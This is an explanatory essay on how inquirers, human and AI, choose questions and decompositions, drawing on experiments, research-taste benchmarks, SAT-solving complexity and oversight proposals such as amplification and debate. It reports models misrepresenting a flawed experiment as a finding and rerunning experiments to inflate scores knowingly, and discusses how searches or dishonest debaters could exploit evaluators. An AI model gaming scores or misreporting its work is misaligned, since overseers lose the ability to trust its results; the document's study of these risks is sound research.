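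In one experiment, 20 university students learned to program BigTrak, a toy tank that could move, turn and fire. They then had to work out for themselves what a key marked RPT did when followed by a number N. Most began by assuming that N was a count, so that RPT 3 would repeat the whole program, or its last step, three times. In fact, RPT N repeats the last N steps once. To discover this, students had to stop treating N as the number of repetitions and think of it as determining which steps to repeat. Nineteen of the 20 succeeded within 45 minutes.

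Klahr and Dunbar called seven of the students theorists, because these students thought of the correct rule before they had conclusive evidence and then tested it. The other 13, the experimenters, at some point tried programs without a particular hypothesis until the results suggested the rule. They ran about twice as many experiments as the theorists and took about twice as long.

In a second study, Klahr and Dunbar asked ten new people to list as many possible rules as they could before running any experiments. Half of them listed the correct rule, and all ten later discovered it, typically much faster than the first group. The groups were small, but this suggests that a simple meta-level question, "What else could it be?", can replace some undirected exploration. It probably worked so well because the correct rule, repeating the last few steps, was an idea everyone already understood.

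### Which questions are allowed and which are good

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka described inquiry as a game between an inquirer and a source of answers, which he called Nature. At each turn, the inquirer either draws a conclusion from what she knows or asks a question. She may ask a question only after establishing its presupposition, so she has to know, for instance, that somebody took the horse before she can ask who took it. She can then use the answer as a premise.

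Hintikka liked to illustrate the skill of choosing questions with a Sherlock Holmes story. A racehorse disappears from its stable at night, and Holmes draws attention to the watchdog. Was there a dog in the stable? Did it bark? Whom would a watchdog not bark at? Anyone could answer these questions, and the answers together point to the horse's own trainer, but it took skill to think of asking about the dog.

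Hintikka compared the rules of this game to those of chess. Someone who knows only how the pieces move can avoid illegal moves, but playing well also requires strategy. No program could supply a perfect strategy for every inquiry, because no algorithm can always tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises in first-order logic.

The rules also allow an enormous number of questions. A yes-or-no question presupposes only that something is or isn't the case, so an inquirer may ask one about anything, just as the cut rule lets a prover introduce any lemma. Even if a supervisor checked that every question in a tree of workers had a true presupposition, all of the questions could still be useless.

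### Scoring questions against a fixed list

Psychologists have a theory of which questions are good. The inquirer lists the possible hypotheses, gives each a probability, and works out what each one predicts. The best question is then usually the one expected to reduce her uncertainty most. In *Asking the Right Questions About the Psychology of Human Inquiry* (2019), Anna Coenen, Jonathan Nelson and Todd Gureckis reviewed this approach and pointed out a central limit. The theory assumes that the inquirer already has a suitable set of hypotheses, but outside the laboratory people have to come up with their own.

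BigTrak shows why this matters. Each row gives the extra actions that the three rules predict after a short program:

| Program | Repeat the whole program N times | Repeat the last step N times | Repeat the last N steps once (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move, RPT 1 | Move | Move | Move |
| Move, fire, RPT 1 | Move, fire | Fire | Fire |
| Move, fire, RPT 2 | Move, fire, move, fire | Fire, fire | Move, fire |

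If the three rules are equally likely, the student's uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. One bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The program in the top row gives her no information. The middle one separates one rule from the other two and provides about 0.92 bits on average. The bottom one identifies the rule and provides all 1.58 bits, so the theory correctly ranks it first.

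Suppose she hasn't thought of the correct rule. With two rules on her list, the middle and bottom programs are each worth one bit, so the theory gives her no reason to prefer either. But if she runs the middle one, BigTrak fires, and she wrongly concludes that RPT repeats the last step N times. If she runs the bottom one, BigTrak moves and fires once, which neither of her rules predicted, so she learns she needs a new hypothesis.

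She could add "none of these" to the list and give it a probability, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because the calculation needs a prediction and "none of these" doesn't predict anything in particular.

### Choosing the next experiment

AI models now choose experiments very well on some research problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code, runs each experiment on a single graphics processor and reports the results. The model can keep designing experiments until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed.

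Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, and at least two attempted each task under the same conditions. They compared every model with the best of these attempts. If the expert needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. An average Claude Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

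The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of processor time, have improved much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months. So the recent acceleration has mostly been in reaching a given result with fewer or shorter experiments.

TasteVal also tests a division of labour, since the model that chooses the experiments never sees the code. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when the jobs were split and 0.80 when it did everything itself. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction, but they don't suggest that splitting the jobs does much harm. One long-running agent that remembered every earlier result still chose the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn note that more time allows more rounds of learning, whereas more processors only allow more experiments in each round.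 Their results therefore don't show how well a large group of short-lived workers would choose.

A clear score seems to have helped the models. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison could still see their scores. But a drop is plausible, and researchers often have to work without a reliable score.

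None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. This was true of the experts' submissions as well as the models', so it does not prove that models lack originality. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed a published component. TasteVal gives everyone the problem and the goal, and recombining known methods was enough to do well.

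In biology, models are less good at choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. Each model saw the evidence the laboratory had at the time and had to commit to a next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the criteria, but these came from what each laboratory decided, so a model could lose marks for a different but equally sensible experiment. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. People in the tumour experiment had a similar difficulty when they knew the story about the general but didn't think of using it.

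### Choosing what to study

A model that chooses good experiments for a given problem may still choose poor problems. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) showed 19 models summaries of 22 papers by the political scientist James Snyder, then asked each model to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which. They judged separately which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which proposal would teach people more about something important.

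GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but most leading models released since January 2026 have won this comparison. The best won 93% of the time, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*. On the importance of the question, only Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder, and no OpenAI model won half of its comparisons.

The human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better, so we can't safely conclude that models have learned how to study a question but not which one to study. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political question is definite enough for a model to aim at. If experts can't agree on it, training workers to recognise it will be hard, and it would be better to use a tree to pursue several people's choices than to look for a single best question.

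Epoch AI, a research organisation, found almost the opposite pattern when it gave models tasks from its own work. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the tested models' abilities.

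The two results may be consistent, because Hall and Myers's graders only read the designs. A design can convince a reader and still contain a fault like Astra's, which someone may notice only after running it.

In November, Epoch tested six newer or competing models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar behaviour in two long runs. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards, although more than half of their budget for AI model calls was left.

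Starting again with fresh copies of a model reduces reliance on a first attempt only if the copies have different ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were not duplicates. The AI models that replaced Picbreeder's users also kept returning to the same choices.

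Epoch has also tested whether models can make a discovery from beginning to end. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new way of training language models, and compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques, while Fable 5's method achieved none. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed they knew this would exaggerate their results.

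Newer models that were probably trained on the paper still didn't match its result. Having the idea was therefore not enough, and a model that fails to make a discovery unaided may still have had the idea.

Another way to test a model's choice of problems is to see whether researchers later choose the same ones. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in 2026. The models came fairly close to the broad directions researchers took, but fell far short on concrete approaches. This test is good for measuring whether a model's choices match its field's, but a model would get little credit for an excellent question that nobody else pursued in 2026.

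### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto also compared research ideas from an AI system with ideas from 49 specialists in language processing, who each wrote one. Reviewers rated the ideas without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the specialists' ideas averaged 4.84. The specialists may not have submitted their best work, since many had thought of their idea on the spot.

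In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned AI or human ideas. Each expert spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper. When other researchers reviewed the papers, scores for the AI ideas had fallen significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

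The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap is out of date. But the experiment shows why it is hard to choose a question in advance. Expert reviewers systematically overestimated one group of ideas, even though they read full proposals. A worker with 15 minutes to decide which subquestion deserves a large budget would probably do no better, though small pilot experiments could help.

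### Are questions or tests scarcer?

Epoch interviewed AI researchers in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. The researchers' descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning were vital but took much less time than writing code and running experiments. A tool that produces more hypotheses would not save such a researcher much time.

If AI makes hypotheses easier to produce but not to test, untested ones will accumulate. A model can write a hundred hypotheses about a disease in minutes, while testing one in animals may take months. Research as a whole would then speed up only if testing did too.

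A longer list of hypotheses doesn't necessarily contain more good ones. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 20 hypotheses a month, exactly one of which would lead to something important, and can test 12. If it chooses at random, it has a 60% chance of testing the important one. If AI adds 20 more hypotheses and none of them is important, the chance falls to 30%. The laboratory would then need a better way to rank its hypotheses. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between pairs of research proposals, and the best model agreed with experts only 60% of the time.

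The balance may be different in mathematics, where computers can check finished proofs quickly and AI systems have recently settled many well-known problems. If that continues, mathematicians could run short of famous questions before ways to answer them. OpenAI could give its model thousands of problems because people had already written them down. But somebody has to think of a new problem before anyone can rank it or assign it to a worker, just as somebody had to think of the correct rule for BigTrak's RPT key.

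## Is choosing the decomposition as hard as solving the problem?

Boolean satisfiability lets people compare the effort of choosing a subquestion with the effort of answering it. The problem is to decide whether somebody can assign true or false to a set of variables so that a formula holds. The formula is usually a list of clauses, like those in resolution proofs. Here is a small example:

- x, or y
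- not x, or z
- not y, or not z

If x is true, the second clause requires z to be true, and the third then requires y to be false. This satisfies all three clauses. With n variables there are 2^n possible assignments, so nobody can try them all for a large formula.

How hard it is to choose a good split depends on whether we consider the hardest possible formulas, a single formula with a hidden shortcut, or many related formulas.

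### Any variable gives a split

Finding some decomposition is trivial. A worker can always pick a variable x and ask whether there is a solution with x true and whether there is one with x false. Computer scientists call this branching, and it takes no insight.

The choice of variable can still matter a great deal. Suppose a formula has 22 variables, and four of its clauses together rule out every combination of values for two of them, a and b. A worker who branches on a first finds a contradiction at once on both sides, while one who branches on the other 20 variables first could meet the same contradiction in 2^20 = 1,048,576 branches.

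The best-known branching method is DPLL. After each branch, it fills in any values that the clauses now force, like z in the first example. Liberatore (2000), in *On the complexity of choosing the branching literal in DPLL*, proved that choosing the branch that leads to the smallest possible search tree is NP-hard, like some metareasoning problems, and also at least as hard as establishing that a formula has no solution.

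A short argument, based on lemmas in Liberatore's follow-up paper, *Complexity Results on DPLL and Resolution* (2002), shows why:

- Take a formula F with n variables, and suppose nobody knows whether it has a solution.
- Add a formula H with different variables. H has no solution, but proving this by branching takes a larger tree than F could ever need.
- The combined formula has no solution, because H has none.
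- If F has no solution either, the smallest tree branches only on F's variables. If F does have a solution, branching on F never rules everything out, so the smallest tree branches only on H's variables.

Anyone who can name the best first variable can therefore tell whether F has a solution. But whoever built the combined formula already knew that it had no solution, so the best decomposition can be harder to find than the answer to the question.

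A worker doesn't need to find the best branch, though, because she could work on F and H in turn. If she handled each well, she would need only about twice the effort that the best choice would take. Liberatore also points out that one choice may be hard to make perfectly even when the rest of a proof is easy to find.

### Finding a fairly short proof

In resolution, the simple proof system that needs very long proofs of the pigeonhole principle, even finding a proof close to the shortest is hard. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (2025) gives the standard definition that a proof system is automatable if some method always finds a proof in time polynomial in the size of the formula and of its shortest proof. If the polynomial is the square, for example, the method can take up to a million steps when the formula and its shortest proof have a total size of 1,000.

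Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved that unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution refutation in time polynomial in the size of the formula and its shortest refutation. P and NP are generally believed to differ, but this has not been proved.

The proof turns a formula F into another formula, G, which encodes, roughly, the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. A refutation is a proof that F has no solution.

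- Suppose F has a solution. Then G is false, and there is a short proof of this. The solution makes the first line of the supposed refutation true, then the next, and so on. But a refutation has to end with an empty clause, which nothing can make true.
- Suppose F has no solution. Then every resolution refutation of G is enormously long. Its length grows exponentially, with an exponent close to the square root of G's size.

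Someone with a method that always found fairly short proofs could tell which case holds by running it on G for a limited time. If a proof appeared, F would have a solution.

This theorem supports the objection for proofs that may reuse earlier results. A tree-like proof, by contrast, uses each intermediate result only once, like a tree of workers who never share answers. Atserias and Müller mention a method for finding tree-like proofs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. A good tree may therefore be easier to find than a good set of lemmas, but it may also be far longer than a proof that reuses lemmas.

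The theorem leaves open whether a fast method could find a proof in some stronger system. People do something like this when they add colours to a chessboard. For several stronger systems, the evidence that short proofs are hard to find depends on common encryption methods being secure. According to *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026), researchers had only partial results for an important group of systems between resolution and the strongest systems they usually study.

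### Ten variables out of a hundred

Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, tried to explain why programs often solve huge formulas despite results like these. They proposed that many formulas have a backdoor, a small set of variables that makes the rest easy to solve once they are given values. Their definition assumes a fast method that solves some formulas and rejects the others. A set of variables is a strong backdoor if the fast method can solve what remains of the formula whatever values those variables take.

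Suppose a formula has 100 variables, and ten of them form a strong backdoor. Someone who knows which ten only has to check 2^10 = 1,024 cases. Without that knowledge, she could try all of the roughly 17 trillion sets of ten, each with 1,024 cases, for a total of about 1.8 × 10^16. This is an upper limit, because she can abandon a set as soon as the fast method rejects one of its cases.

| Approach | Cases | Time at a billion cases a second |
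|---|---|---|
| Use the right ten variables | 1,024 | a microsecond |
| Try every set of ten | up to 1.8 × 10^16 | up to 205 days |
| Try random sets of 20 | 9.8 × 10^13 on average | 27 hours |
| Try every assignment | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

In this example, nearly all the work goes into choosing the decomposition. Trying every set takes about 17 trillion times as much work as using the right one. But trying every assignment takes about 70 trillion times as much work as trying every set, so choosing the decomposition is much easier than solving the problem without one.

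Random sets of 20 do better because a larger set is more likely to include the right ten. About one in 94 million sets of 20 includes them, compared with one in 17 trillion sets of ten, and this more than makes up for the million cases that each larger set requires. Williams and colleagues proved that trying random sets larger than the backdoor is a better strategy in general. A searcher can therefore do better by asking a less precise question than which ten are right.

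Different workers can also test different sets without communicating. Ten thousand computers would test every set of ten in half an hour, so in this case a group can divide the search for the split as well as the work that follows.

Looking for the backdoor saves this much time only if the alternative is brute force and the backdoor is small. If no clause has more than three possibilities, a branching method from 1985 takes time proportional to the formula's length times 1.618^n, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. For 100 variables, that last factor is about 7.9 × 10^20, so looking for the backdoor saves much less than it does over brute force. If the backdoor had 24 variables instead of ten, trying every set of that size would take longer than trying every assignment.

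### Backdoors in real problems

Williams and colleagues looked for backdoors in five practical formulas that had solutions. For such formulas they needed only a weaker kind of backdoor, a set of variables for which at least one choice of values makes the rest of the formula easy to solve. A formula for planning deliveries, with 6,783 variables and more than 437,000 clauses, had a backdoor of 12 variables. In the other four, the backdoors they found contained between 14 and 53 variables, out of totals ranging from 1,235 to 8,704.

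The delivery formula has about 2 × 10^37 sets of 12 variables, so nobody could have found the backdoor by trying them all. The program found it with a heuristic that favours variables whose values simplify the formula most. But the program could solve all of these formulas, and harder ones might have much larger backdoors, or backdoors that the heuristic misses.

A heuristic or hunch that is often wrong can still replace an enormous search if the searcher can quickly test where it leads and start again. In the example with ten variables, suppose the heuristic picks a backdoor variable half the time at each step. It then picks all ten in a row once in 1,024 attempts on average. At 1,024 cases per attempt, the search takes about a million cases on average, or a millisecond. If the backdoor had 50 variables, the same heuristic would need about 2^100 cases and would no longer save anything over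 brute force.

Knowing the right split may also not be enough to solve the problem. Suppose someone wants to break a 200-digit number into two prime factors of about 100 digits each. They know which unknowns matter, because the digits of one factor determine the other by division, but there are far too many possible factors to try. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) gives a similar result for satisfiability. Under a weak assumption, there are formulas whose backdoor variables are easy to find but hard to assign correct values to.

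Faster ways of finding a backdoor exist for some kinds of easy formula. In *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT*, Bilyk, Munduzbaev and colleagues (2026) draw a dot for every variable and every clause, and join each variable to the clauses that contain it. Formulas whose drawings have no closed loops are easy to solve. If there are k variables that leave such a formula whatever values they are given, the method finds a set of that size in time proportional to the formula's length. But the time also grows roughly like 2^(2^k). Ignoring constants, that is 256 for k = 3 and 2^1,024 for k = 10, which is far more than the 2^100 assignments that brute force would have to try for 100 variables.

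Bilyk and colleagues also proved that the search becomes much harder if the remaining drawing may contain slightly more complicated loops. No known method then finds the smallest backdoor in time that grows slowly with the formula once k is fixed, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. A usable split is still much easier to find than the best one, since a 2013 method can find a set of at most 2^k variables, which would be eight if three are enough.

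### When many problems share a split

Suppose a company has many scheduling formulas with 100 variables each, and the same ten variables form a backdoor in all of them. It has to find those ten only once. For N formulas, the average number of cases per formula is at most

1.8 × 10^16 / N + 1,024.

| Number of formulas | Cases per formula | Time at a billion cases a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 205 days |
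| 1,000 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 5 hours |
| 1 million | 1.8 × 10^10 | 18 seconds |
| 1 billion | 1.8 × 10^7 | 0.02 seconds |

The choice that made up almost the whole cost of one problem becomes a small cost when the company shares it among a billion.

Experience with related problems can help even if their backdoors aren't exactly the same. If it shows that the ten variables are always among the same 30, there are about 30 million possible sets, and trying them all takes 31 seconds instead of 205 days. A learned heuristic also shortens the search when it makes good choices more likely, even if it doesn't identify the right one. Distillation can store such a heuristic in an agent, so later workers don't have to repeat the search that produced it. AlphaGeometry's training on 100 million generated theorems is also work that needn't be repeated, because the program can use what it learned on every later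 problem.

Researchers have tried for decades to get solvers to learn branching choices. In *Learning to Select Branching Rules in the DPLL Procedure for Satisfiability*, Lagoudakis and Littman observed that no available rule was best in all cases, so they used reinforcement learning to decide which rule to apply at each point in the search. *SAT-ACT* (2026) instead learns preferences between branching choices from how those choices turn out.

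How much this helps in research depends on how similar a new problem is to old ones. DOLORES did far worse without its examples of good decompositions, which suggests that much of its skill came from people's earlier work on similar questions. But many of the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 combine familiar methods, so even a famous open problem may share useful decompositions with solved ones, though nobody can tell in advance how much work this will save.

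### Is changing the representation the hard part?

A backdoor is a set of variables already in the formula. Insight usually changes the description of the problem, which might be harder than finding a backdoor. In *The Roles of Internal Representation and Processing in Problem Solving Involving Insight*, Wareham (2017) analysed a mathematical model of this process, based on a later version of Ohlsson's theory of representational change.

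In the model, a problem consists of objects and the relations between them. As in the matchstick puzzles, the solver may drop some constraints and break up some chunks. She then makes a limited number of moves, using only the chunks that are currently active. The question is whether she can reach the goal this way.

If P and NP differ, no fast method can answer this for every problem. Wareham proved that this holds even if the solver never has to drop a constraint or break up a chunk. Ordinary search alone therefore makes the model intractable, contrary to suggestions that the difficulty comes mainly from changing the representation.

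Wareham then asked which quantities would have to stay small for a fast method to exist, even when the rest of the problem is large. The "no" answers rely on a standard conjecture in complexity theory:

| Quantities that stay small | Is there a fast method? |
|---|---|
| Constraints, types of move, changes of representation, number of moves | No |
| The same, plus the moves available at any time | No |
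| Objects and relations, chunks, constraints, changes of representation, number of moves | No |
| Constraints, types of move, broken chunks, number of moves, active chunks | Yes |
| Constraints, broken chunks, number of moves, moves available at any time, active chunks | Yes |
| Objects and relations, chunks, constraints, types of move, number of moves | Yes |

So even if a solution is short or needs only one change of representation, the solver still needs a description with few active pieces and few moves to choose from.

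Suppose she can drop any combination of three constraints, break up at most one of seven chunks, and make two moves with ten options each. If each chunk can be broken up in only one way, that gives 8 × 8 × 100 = 6,400 combinations, which a group of workers could easily divide. With 10,000 options for each move, there would be 6.4 billion.

The model covers matchstick puzzles well, but it omits much of what makes research difficult. It lists every constraint and type of chunk at the start, so the solver never has to invent a concept like the smallest set in Boolos's proof. It also leaves out the failed attempts that come before the solver changes representation. Wareham removed these because nobody had a formal account of how they influence that change. But the objection to factored cognition is largely about what people learn from such attempts.

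### What worst-case results leave out

A worst-case result shows that no fast method works on every problem of a given kind. It doesn't show how many of those problems are hard, or whether a particular one is. For any single formula, a very short program can print the best branching variable, because it only has to contain the variable's name. The difficulty is in knowing which name to write, and how difficult that is depends on what the searcher already knows.

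The theorems therefore don't rule out great success in practice. Williams and colleagues report that by 2003 programs could handle formulas with up to a million variables and five million clauses. Many formulas from planning and hardware design have small backdoors, while random formulas usually don't.

Worst-case progress can also have little practical use. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that satisfiability with at most three possibilities per clause takes exponential time in the worst case. This removed the assumption behind an earlier result on the difficulty of finding short resolution proofs. It did not affect the assumption that Atserias and Müller used, because the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's fastest algorithm searches exhaustively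 unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

Averaging avoids some of these difficulties, but it requires specifying which problems to average over and how often each occurs. Williams and colleagues noted that nobody knew how to do this even for practical satisfiability problems. It is harder still for research, where the solved problems may be the ones whose useful splits were easiest to find. Success on those problems is weak evidence about a problem that has resisted every known approach, but the theorems can't rule out an easy split that people have missed.

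## Can a result be overseen when the search behind it cannot?

If someone says that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can check it by hand in under a minute, whether the factors came from trying one prime after another, a guess or a sudden insight. A supervisor who can test results this well doesn't need to see the search laid out as a tree of short steps. The difficulty of finding a good decomposition would then delay answers without making them less trustworthy.

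### Generating and evaluating

Saunders's *Amplification Discussion Notes*, a record of an online conversation with Christiano, Dai and Stuhlmüller, splits a creative task into generating solutions and evaluating them. Anyone can use this split without knowing how to solve the problem. Any insight the task needs comes while generating solutions, and the supervisor only has to be sure of the evaluation.

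Saunders asked Christiano whether the generator also had to be safe. One option was to propose only the kinds of solution a person might think of, which are less likely to be harmful and easier to evaluate. The other was to accept proposals from any source, even a brute-force search, and rely on the evaluation. Christiano saw no way to avoid the need for secure evaluation, a test that is reliable even if the source of the proposals is trying to get a harmful one accepted. Imitating people would make harmful proposals rarer without eliminating them, and it might not always be possible.

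A wider search needs better evaluation, even when faulty proposals are rare. Suppose one proposal in a million has a hidden fault that makes it look better than it is. A person comparing ten proposals will almost certainly not encounter a faulty one. A search through a billion will turn up about a thousand, and if it keeps the highest-scoring proposals, it will tend to keep the faulty ones.

Christiano's standard was that the evaluator should know about anything bad in a solution that the process designing it knows about. If the designer doesn't know either, he considered the harm an honest mistake, which a person doing their best to help could also make. An evaluator built as a tree of short-lived workers may have difficulty meeting this standard if the designer has learned things during a long search that it can't put into words.

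Saunders pointed out that a designer might exploit a harmful effect before understanding it. For example, suppose a program that plans factory shifts is scored on output minus recorded pollution. If inspectors record pollution only by day, plans with more night work score better, and the program may choose them long before it could explain why. Christiano replied that a side effect neither side knows about will seldom raise the score. He agreed that it can happen, but none of the cases he knew of threatened humanity's survival. *Amplification Discussion Notes* also gives reasons to worry about honest mistakes: they could build up faster than people correct them, and an AI system might create a successor with different aims before it was capable enough to see the danger.

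Christiano suggested a similar approach for concepts that people don't already have. To find a useful concept of an "elegant" proof, a system could search through many candidates and keep those that best separate successful lines of inquiry from failed ones. People would then ask what else they would infer from a proof being called elegant in this sense, and whether they were happy with those inferences. People can use success rates to determine how well a concept predicts, even if nobody can explain why it works. Stuhlmüller wondered how people could judge the other inferences if the concept was far from any they understood, and Christiano had no general answer.

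### Proofs, programs and benchmarks

Proofs are the closest match to the factoring example. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the checking programs needed only the proof, not an account of how Alpöge and Claude had found it. If the formal statement matches what people meant, even a dishonest prover can't get a false theorem accepted.

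A complete statement is harder to write for something that people will use. A computer could verify that a program always sorts medical records correctly, and the program might still send a copy of each record to a stranger. To prevent this, somebody has to think of it and forbid it in the statement. For a drug or an economic policy, nobody could list every unacceptable effect.

Some research has a goal that can be measured but not completely tested. Anthropic describes automated researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that each try to reduce one kind of misbehaviour in another model. A researcher searches the literature, proposes a method and trains the other model for about 30 minutes, then repeats this many times to improve that model's scores on safety benchmarks. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark can be used to measure whether a method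 works. It contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that flawed human judgement can miss errors.

A benchmark is a much weaker test than a proof checker. After many attempts, the method with the best score may just suit the benchmark's particular questions. People can reduce this risk by testing the final method on new kinds of question and by checking that the model hasn't lost other abilities. They can do this without understanding the search, as long as the search couldn't use those tests.

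### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

An evaluator often has to judge a research plan before any result exists. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to measure how well AI models do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

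Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, close to chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

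The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than guessing. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points. Sarah Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and Astra scored below it.

The models' mistakes were partly systematic. They focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question. Fable 5 was much more accurate on the 74 pairs written for different questions, at 69%. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. A system that searched for proposals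 such a model would rate highly could learn to exploit these biases.

Asking more judges would help if their mistakes were independent. In that case, a majority vote of 11 judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 75% of the time. But copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so their votes would add much less.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the post by Baig and colleagues objected that they had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% figure also covers only pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one proposal seemed clearly better, so people would probably agree less often on an ordinary pair. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal,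 which more time could fix. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

The models are weak at judging proposals but do well at choosing experiments, where Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model was more efficient than human experts. A model choosing experiments can adjust after seeing each result, but a judge of proposals gets no such feedback and has no reliable way to tell a plan that will work from one that only sounds as if it will.

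### Arguments with an error nobody can find

If a supervisor can't judge a plan directly, the system that produced it could argue for it in small steps. The search can then stay hidden as long as the supervisor can see the argument. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges one small part of the dispute.

Suppose one system, the author, has written a large change to a program, and another, the critic, says a certain function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that uses outside code. The author quotes that code's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one installed. The judge only has to check which version is installed.

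Overseeing a result without overseeing the search behind it depends on a critic being able to find any error in the result. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano found ways to deal with evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument in which every step looked plausible. Both sides knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

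Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. A standard test shows quickly that it isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and offers two steps:

- It has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X, other than itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but she would need to know something about the factors to say which. If she could always tell, she could find the factors by repeating the question with different values of X. The dishonest debater can say that the honest debater's proof must also contain an error somewhere.

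A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but Barnes and Christiano thought that similar arguments about physics were much harder to recognise. A debater can build such an argument by repeatedly choosing claims that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that otherwise have about an even chance of being true. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

Random checks don't help much when a single wrong step can invalidate an argument. If one step in a million is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 of them has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Random checks are much more useful when the conclusion would still hold despite a few errors. Suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least 1% of the steps are wrong. Then, if it is false, a judge who checks 300 steps at random has about a 95% chance of finding an error.

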